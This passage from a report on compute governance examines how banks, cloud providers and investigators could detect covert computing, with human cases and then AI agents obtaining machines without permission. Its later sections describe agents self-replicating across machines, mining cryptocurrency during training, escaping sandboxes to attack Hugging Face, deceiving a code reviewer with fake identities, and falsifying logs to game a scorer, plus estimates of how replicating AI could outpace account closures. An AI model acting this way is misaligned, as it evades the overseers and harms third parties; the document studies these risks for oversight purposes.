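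Banks have stronger legal grounds than cloud providers for treating split transactions as suspicious. Structuring is itself an offence, so a series of deposits just under the limit is evidence of a crime, whereas many customers routinely buy computing power from three companies to get better prices or guard against failures. Banks also have a strong incentive to report, since FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, though this may lead them to report too much. A cloud provider that fails to notice a split training run usually faces no comparable penalty.

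### What payments would show about a buyer

If a firm rents machines from ten cloud providers and pays them all from one bank account, its bank can see the full list of payees, dates and amounts, which no single provider can. The amounts also give a rough ceiling on the computation. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 H100-hours, which at 40% of peak performance comes to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

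The ceiling is much less reliable than one from a provider's own records. A payment to Amazon may cover storage, databases or many other services, and the bank doesn't normally receive an itemised bill. The price per chip-hour also varies by customer and contract. The bank statement can show a reseller's name instead of the provider's. Some start-ups use free credits from a cloud company, which involve no bank payment.

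The customer can also divide the payments among several companies and banks. This takes more effort than splitting only the work, because each front company needs a bank account and a believable source of funds. Banks may be better than cloud providers at questioning the source of funds, since they already have to do it for other reasons. But if a state or a wealthy investor supplies clean money to an apparently normal AI start-up, which then pays a well-known company for a lawful service, the bank may have nothing to question.

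Banks also need to know what to look for. None of the twelve notices, advisories, alerts and trend analyses that FinCEN lists for fiscal 2025 is about purchases of computing power. They cover subjects such as fentanyl, oil smuggling, terrorist financing and deepfakes. FinCEN could issue an alert about computing power, but the alert would have to describe a pattern that distinguishes a covert buyer from the many AI companies whose largest expense is cloud computing.

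An investigator who already suspects a company can do much more with the same records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* proposes auditing organisations that authorities suspect of buying undisclosed computing power. An auditor could compare the company's payments with the computing power it has declared, ask each payee for its rental records, and look for other companies funded from the same source.

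## Cases of hidden computing by people, and how they came to light

An auditor needs a suspect to start with, and the seven cases below show how suspects have been identified in the past. In each case, prosecutors, a victim or news organisations have described both the computing and what exposed it. The last three involve Chinese companies and chips that US rules stopped them from buying, and no public finding has established that these arrangements broke the law.

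| Case | Scale | Duration | Who noticed | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, Russia | $17,700 of damage | May–September 2017 | The centre's security department | Attempt to connect an isolated supercomputer to the internet |
| Charles O. Parks III, mining on two clouds | Over $3.5 million of computing | January–August 2021 | The cloud providers | Odd usage and unpaid bills |
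| Criminals using a stolen key to an AI service | One key | About three weeks | Anthropic | Misuse of its model |
| Copying of Anthropic's models through false accounts | Over 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign | May–July 2026 | Anthropic | Matching prompts and links between accounts |
| Chinese firm renting servers in Malaysia | 300 servers | Unknown | Journalists | Staff flying in with hard drives |
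| INF Tech and servers bought in Indonesia | About 2,300 chips | From October 2025 | Journalists | People who knew of the deal |
| Megaspeed and its Chinese customers | $13.3 billion of contracts | 2024–2025 | US officials, then journalists | Volume of purchases, trade records, internal documents |

Power use, which researchers have studied so closely, exposed none of these cases as far as the public accounts go.

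### Mining on machines that others paid for

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, a cryptocurrency influencer from Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known cloud providers without paying for it, and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He registered numerous accounts under various names, companies and email addresses, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. He also persuaded the providers to give him higher service levels and, according to the office's earlier *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), to defer his bills.

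The providers noticed questionable usage and mounting debts, but Parks deflected their questions. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, although he had no such company and no students. The provider could probably have tested this story against its own records, because students' demand would rise and fall during the day, while a mining program keeps machines busy around the clock. Prosecutors don't say what ended the scheme. Parks was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining stopped.

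Parks was almost certain to leave the bill unpaid, because he used $3.5 million of computing to make $1 million and could profit only if somebody else bore the cost. A covert AI developer who wants the finished model can afford to pay on time, which would give the provider's billing department no reason to ask what the computing was for.

The Sarov miners were insiders and took far less. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reports that three employees mined for about five months, mostly at night and on unused computers. A court sentenced one of them to more than three years in a penal colony. ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for 'Bitcoin Mining Plot'* says that the supercomputer was supposed to stay off the internet, and that an attempt to connect it alerted the security department. If the first attempt raised the alert,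 five months of mining is hard to explain. The miners may have used other machines first, or the security department may have been slow to act.

This kind of alarm works only where outside connections are forbidden. Almost every cloud customer connects to the internet, so a cloud provider would need a subtler rule.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on criminals and state-backed groups that used Anthropic's Claude models, describes attackers who stole several keys from a company's software suppliers. These keys are codes that let software send requests to a model and charge them to the key's owner. The attackers used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another intrusion, attackers used a developer's stolen login token to take over everything the victim ran in the cloud in about three hours.

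Three weeks is too short for a large training run on hijacked machines. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 138,000 H100s, and very few victims have close to that many. But a thief who only wants to run a finished model can start on a few servers within hours, and benefits from each day the bill goes unchecked.

### Networks of false accounts

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says that Chinese laboratories have used false accounts to distil the model, which means training a less capable model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but it is improper to distil a competitor's model against that company's terms. Distillation also lets the copier use less computing power, because the original developer has already done the expensive training.

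Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic linked the accounts in several ways. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Request metadata (the technical information attached to each request) led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in Moonshot's case it matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. A single request could look harmless, but the pattern became clear when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt,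 all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A cloud provider could use payments, timing and login addresses in much the same way, but it couldn't compare prompts, because it doesn't ordinarily read its customers' data. This is a serious limitation, because according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba all used a single fixed prompt, which let Anthropic treat them as one coordinated effort.

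Even a company that reads its customers' content can miss its purpose. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation exposed the fraud.

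Counting requests per account would also give uneven results. The September report has enough figures for a rough calculation, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) has the figures for Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

| Campaign | Requests per day | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
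| Zhipu, over ten days | 77,000 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot's relay of customer requests, over ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Someone who uses a chatbot at work can easily send six requests a day. A limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also catch most ordinary customers, so links between accounts matter much more for detection than the volume of any single account.

The copying continued after Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic's accusation in June covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September report attributes over 151 million to Alibaba for May to July, or about 1.6 million a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have traced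 more accounts to it later, but at least some of the traffic continued for weeks after the first count.

These figures come from a company writing about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven laboratories Anthropic named in September. The FBI and two other US agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Their accusation supports the general claim but does not confirm Anthropic's count of exchanges.

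### Renting restricted chips in third countries

Mining and false accounts involve deceiving the company that runs the machines, but Chinese companies that rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia often didn't need to deceive the company they rented from.

US rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restriction to chips exported to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review explains that this wording did not expressly cover a data centre in, for example, Malaysia that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. In 2025 the agency said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services. Renting therefore appeared lawful, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.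 The agency did not announce until November 2026 that, in its view, the 2023 rule had already covered some of this renting.

INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, used an arrangement of this type. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid around $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after securing INF Tech as a client. Indosat's chief executive defended the business, saying that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, goes through the same regulation. PC Gamer says the servers ended up in China, which is hard to reconcile with the view of export lawyers it cites that the arrangement complied with US rules. The lawyers' view would fit better if the servers stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely.

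Another company took more trouble to avoid attention. *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* describes four Chinese nationals who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives, each carrying tens of terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre. Carrying the data by hand avoided a large upload from China that someone monitoring network traffic might have noticed, but the data centre's operator still knew about the rental. The trade ministry opened an inquiry only after a press report, and the inquiry concerned Malaysian law, which the practice did not appear to break.

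Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is by far the largest case and the most disputed. It emerged in 2023 from the offshore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The scale of its purchases first drew official suspicion, which led a US official to visit its data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Officials worried that Megaspeed might send it elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China.

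The inquiry then moved slowly. US officials made another inspection in June 2025, which The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* describes as a check on shipments. In early 2026 Indonesian police searched the company's local branch at the FBI's request. An official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) said they found no GPUs and racks that appeared never to have been used. The same official said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

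Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals, which presumably came from someone with access to Megaspeed's files. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* summarises the findings, including that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, ordered 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion. On 23 November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns about possible diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

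Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the contracts do not identify the final users of the computing power or establish that Chinese companies accessed it remotely. They also contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Investigators with the company's own paperwork could therefore add up its orders and still not know what the machines were doing or for whom.

Trade records gave an earlier and broader but less detailed view. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that Aivres, a Californian server maker with a Chinese parent company, shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients included Megaspeed and another provider, Aolani, which between them serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Aivres had also supplied the racks in the INF Tech case.

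In November 2025 Nvidia began to report sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of its billing address. The change showed that another $7.9 billion of billings from 2024 came from customers headquartered in China. The earlier figures had missed this amount because they were sorted by billing address, not because anyone had hidden shipments. Nvidia cautions that the location of a customer's headquarters may differ from that of the end user and from where the equipment goes.

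In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator with 10,000 chips could comply and still rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company. Physical smuggling leaves a more direct trail. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a restricted rack found in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer.

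### The cases beside a frontier training run

The table shows how much computation six of the cases could have supported, compared with a 10^26 FLOP run. It omits the stolen key case because nobody has published how much the attackers used the key. Each row depends on an assumption, and the chips run at 40% of peak in every row except Sarov and Alibaba.

| Case | Assumption | Total FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
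|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | The whole supercomputer at full speed for five months | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Alibaba's copying | 2,000 tokens per answer, from the trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| Parks | $3.5 million spent at October 2026 prices | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Malaysian rental | 2,400 H100s for 100 days | 8.3 × 10^24 | 8% |
| INF Tech | 32 racks of 72 chips for 100 days | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% |
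| Apex's order from Megaspeed | 440 racks of 72 chips for 100 days | 2.5 × 10^26 | 250% |

The Sarov figure is a generous upper limit, based on the speed of one petaflop (10^15 operations per second) that Gizmodo gives for the machine. Parks would have got much less computation for his money in 2021 than the table suggests, because the H100 did not yet exist. The Alibaba figure is uncertain because the size of Claude is not public, and long requests could raise the figure severalfold. Even if it is a hundred times too low, the campaign used only about 2% of the computation in the large run.

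The last row is the least certain because Reuters' documents do not give the number of chips in each system. The order works out at about $3.5 million per system, close to the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for each 72-chip rack, so it is reasonable to assume that each system was a full rack. On that basis, the order would equal about 72,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 run in about 40 days.

Victims noticed the small cases, and outsiders exposed the large ones. Sarov lost the use of its own machine and Parks's providers lost money, so both had a reason to look. Indosat and Megaspeed, by contrast, were being paid. They knew the name of the company on the contract, but that knowledge stayed with them until officials or reporters asked. Press reports also prompted Microsoft's 2025 inquiry into the Israeli military unit. The optimistic argument's fourth premise, that the provider knows who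 is behind the usage, can therefore be true without helping anyone outside the company.

Outsiders were also slow. More than two years passed between the first US visit to Megaspeed's data centre and the blacklisting, long enough for a customer with 29,000 H100s to complete seven runs of 10^26 FLOP one after another.

### Why the list gives no detection rate

The share of covert computing that comes to light is the number of discovered cases divided by the number of all cases, and the list gives only the first number. Seven discoveries could equally come from eight attempts, a discovery rate of nearly 90%, or from 700 attempts, a rate of 1%. Adding more discovered cases to the table would not help determine which rate is closer to the truth.

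The list is also a biased sample of covert computing. It over-represents people whose schemes had victims, because victims complain and prosecutors publish their convictions. It also over-represents careless people such as Parks, who talked on YouTube about a "crypto script" that had earned him a year's income in ten days of work. A firm that paid its bills, kept its contracts modest in size and employed discreet staff would be hard to detect, which is why it would be a worry and why it would be missing from the list.

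Some successful detections are also missing from the public record. A provider that refuses a suspicious customer or closes a suspicious account has little reason to announce it, and may prefer that competitors and other customers not find out. The record could therefore make providers look less watchful than they are. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large this effect is.

An average of the durations in the table would be just as misleading, because it would include only schemes that somebody ended or reported. Schemes that are still running have no end date, so the true average could be far longer than three weeks or eight months.

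Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden group by comparing two independent searches. Suppose trade analysts found 20 covert projects and the police found 15, with five on both lists. The police would have found a quarter of the analysts' cases, so they had probably found about a quarter of all cases, which would put the total at around 60. If the two searches share leads, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The searches in the Megaspeed case were not independent, since the New York Times learned about the official inspections from people familiar with them.

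A provider could measure its own detection rate by hiring testers to open a known number of accounts under false pretences and counting how many its staff caught. The result would apply only to the disguises the testers thought of, and staff who knew that a test was under way would probably look harder than usual.

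## AI systems that obtain computing power without permission

Everyone in these cases started with a name, a job or some money. An AI system acting on its own would start with none of these, but researchers have worried since at least 2023 that it might obtain computing power anyway and keep growing.

### The argument for unnoticed growth

In July 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation", according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In this scenario, an agent (a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks by itself) would make money through freelance work or cybercrime, spend it on computing power, install copies of itself on the new machines and adapt to obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on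 Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) adds that the copies could pay for further copies, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors. In 2024 METR introduced a threat model called rogue replication, which Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* as covering autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

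For the AI to grow large in this way, five things have to be true.

1. Its model files are somewhere its developer cannot reach.
2. It earns or steals more than its machines cost.
3. It gets new machines without a provider stopping it.
4. Its copies install themselves and keep running.
5. New copies appear faster than people shut old ones down.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The 2023 paper does not require the AI to escape by itself, because someone might leak or steal the files, and an openly released model does not even need to be stolen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a single person could deliberately let loose a capable agent without safeguards. That person could also lend it a passport and a bank account.

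However, banks and cloud providers already check their customers, so an AI agent with no legal identity might never get an account. If it did, it would have to pass these checks again for every new account and pay every bill on time.

Cryptocurrency weakens this objection, because an AI could hold it without a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, since people exchange it so easily for goods and services. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. But cryptocurrency would not get an AI past a provider that requires customers to verify their identity, and a provider is unlikely to sign a contract for 29,000 chips with an anonymous customer.

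*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and predicts a kind of natural selection, in which copies that are better at earning money and evading detection replace the rest. This could happen only if the copies differed. Identical copies of one model would tend to choose the same suppliers and make the same mistakes, so a provider that found one would know how to look for the others. Anthropic linked false accounts in a similar way, by their matching prompts.

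### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI would need to replicate itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model files out of a protected system, installing them on new machines and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks required for financial services. In the original tests, models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks.

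Air and colleagues report that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The score counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which flatters it as a measure of covert ability. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 7% chance of success on each has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

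A customer who fails an identity check nine times before passing would give the provider a good reason to look closer.

Later models did much better on the eleven of the 20 groups that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These figures average several kinds of task, so they are not pass rates for identity checks. The leading models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This weakens the counter-argument, which relies on the early steps being the hard ones.

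AISI still considered success in real conditions unlikely, because an AI would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had a 60% chance of success, the AI would complete all four about 13% of the time. An AI that could retry would do better, but each failure might alert someone.

More recent evidence on false identities comes from an August 2026 AISI report, described by the news site Forkast, on 122 cybersecurity test runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case an agent invented several online identities and used them to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. When others began to question the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An online persona is much easier to create than a verified company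 with a bank account, but the case shows an agent deceiving a real person who was supposed to check the code.

AISI's report found no evidence that models try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite research in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which an automated process periodically shuts down parts of a service that an agent has to maintain. In such tests the researchers provide the machines, so the agent does not have to get past a cloud provider's checks.

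### Copying from machine to machine

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a way for an AI agent to obtain computing power without renting it. They told an agent to break into another computer and install a working language model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. The target had one easily exploited security flaw and no additional defences.

| Model | Released | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
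|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own files, so they copied an openly available Qwen model. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one needed only one A100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the H100.

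The researchers also set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from the first machine to the second, and each new copy attacked the next machine. Making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. However, the researchers had supplied suitable GPUs and arranged for each copy to find the next target.

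A population of self-copying AI systems grows only if each copy produces more than one successor before someone removes it. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. Each attempt requires a vulnerable machine with a large enough GPU, and such machines are expensive, so their owners have a reason to monitor them.

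Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. His objection is fair for the success rates, since nobody was defending the targets. But the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months across three Claude releases, so an estimate based on last year's models would be badly out of date.

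Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so replication no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### Mining during a training run

Laboratory tests do not show who would notice an AI misusing machines in ordinary operation. The first incident to provide some evidence involved ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the model was being trained by reinforcement learning on Alibaba Cloud when the cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

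The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. The violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team found the cause only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with its own records of the agent's actions. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used some of the GPUs already assigned to the project to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

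The firewall detected the agent's activity through network traffic, as the first few steps of the optimistic argument would predict. The team says its training curves had not alerted it to the problem. Mining is also the misuse that cloud companies are best prepared to detect. If the agent had used the GPUs to run a second language model, the firewall might have detected much less.

Alibaba Cloud could not have determined from its firewall records alone that an AI agent was responsible, because only the customer had a log of the agent's actions. Customers that keep no such log might spend weeks searching for a human intruder.

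The agent made no reported attempt to gain more machines, apart from probing the internal network. The team did not report how many GPUs were involved or how long the mining lasted, so the amount of computing power the agent diverted before the first alert is unknown.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached someone else's machines during a July 2026 test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The company had placed the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined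 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes signs of trouble going back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to misuse the package store in June |
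| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a test but advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed under heavy agent activity | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the store offline and revoked credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data |
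| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to a test | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff discovered the administrator-level break-in. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came eleven days after the agents reached the internet and nine weeks after the first message between them in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to both missing signs and not acting on them. Not acting seems the more serious problem, because the June alert led responders to the right test and to the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders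 responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection to the break-in when it found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account. Hugging Face recognised that account and the name of an OpenAI server from its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, as two cloud providers would if a customer had split a job between them. They could compare their evidence quickly because one of them was a victim and had said so publicly.

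The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its platform had not been compromised. Earlier, in May, agents had used login tokens that other people had accidentally published to set up a small application on Hugging Face's hosting service. These incidents count as obtaining new machines, and in the last two the use appeared under an innocent customer's name.

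However, the agents do not seem to have broken into the machines for their computing power. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's account of the break-in lists stolen credentials, code and data, but no copy of a model running on Hugging Face's machines. The agents depended on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and OpenAI was able to stop them.

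Eleven days therefore can't be taken as a typical detection time for a covert AI. These agents were easier to detect than a careful system would be, because they crashed the package store, published stolen material on public sites and sent thousands of messages. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have classified the activity as unsafe. But the company owned the machines, could read the agents' reasoning and received several alerts, which gave it much more access and information than a cloud provider normally has.

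The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If an AI can edit the log its monitors rely on, the monitors need evidence from a source it cannot alter, like the firewall in the ROME case. METR's investigation was limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings.

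### What a small start could afford

Renting an H100 continuously at the October price of $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month. The 122-billion-parameter model in the copying experiment ran on two H100s, so an independent copy would have to earn about $4,000 a month to cover its rent. That is similar to the main expense of a small business with one employee.

A cluster at the US licensing threshold has 760 H100s, 380 times as many chips as a population starting with two, and costs $1.5 million a month. A 10^26 FLOP training run completed in 100 days needs 29,000 chips, which cost $58 million a month. The population would have to double almost 14 times to grow from two chips to that many.

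How long that takes depends on what the copies earn. If they spend all their income on more machines, and prices stay the same, then

chips next month = chips this month × income per dollar of rent × share of accounts that survive

The growth figures in the table are for a case where every account stays open. The last column gives the share of accounts that providers, banks or police would have to close each month to stop that growth.

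| Income per dollar of rent | Months to reach 16 H100s | 760 H100s | 29,000 H100s | Monthly closures that stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | 43 | 122 | 196 | 5% |
| $1.20 | 11 | 33 | 53 | 17% |
| $2.00 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 50% |

If each copy earns 20% more than its rent, closing one account in six every month is enough to stop the AI's growth. But an AI with a large profit margin could lose a third of its accounts each month and still expand. The tests described above do not measure how much an unsupervised agent can earn, so earnings are the weakest point in any forecast. The table also favors the AI at the larger sizes, because tens of thousands of agents selling the same services would push down their own prices.

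An AI could avoid most of the waiting by stealing money. With $1 million, it could rent 500 H100s for a month, and $190 million would pay for the whole 10^26-operation run. But it would have to spend the money without attracting attention, so it would more plausibly rent a few servers at a time and run copies of an existing model on them.

Seizing machines would avoid the cost of renting them, but the incidents so far have been small. Even if each of the 41 machines at Hugging Face had been a server with eight H100s, which is unlikely for machines that process datasets, they would have had 328 chips in total, about 1% of the number in the large cluster.

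An AI that already works inside a large developer would need far fewer steps to obtain computing power. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Such a group would not need a bank account, a false identity or a cloud contract. At the end of 2025, 0.1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity was about 1,700 H100-equivalents, enough to hold around 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Renting that much would cost $3.4 million a month, but agents using it inside the company would receive no bill, and only the developer's own staff and monitoring systems could notice the unauthorised work.

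## Finding data centres and chips outside the cloud

A state or a rich company could avoid cloud providers by spending about a billion dollars on 29,000 H100 chips of its own. Investigators could then look for the data centre that houses them, or count the chips that manufacturers have sold and try to work out where they went. Researchers outside government now do both, mostly from public sources.

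### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find AI data centres. They usually start with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database, and then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

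Cooling fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Commercial images, at 30 centimetres or less per pixel, show individual fans. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, which lists their number and capacity.

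Cooling is the most useful clue to size because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each.

The towers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the computing equipment accounts for somewhat less. For Google, Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs up to 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment, and the correct divisor for cooling lies between 1 and that figure. Taking 1.1,

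210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of computing equipment

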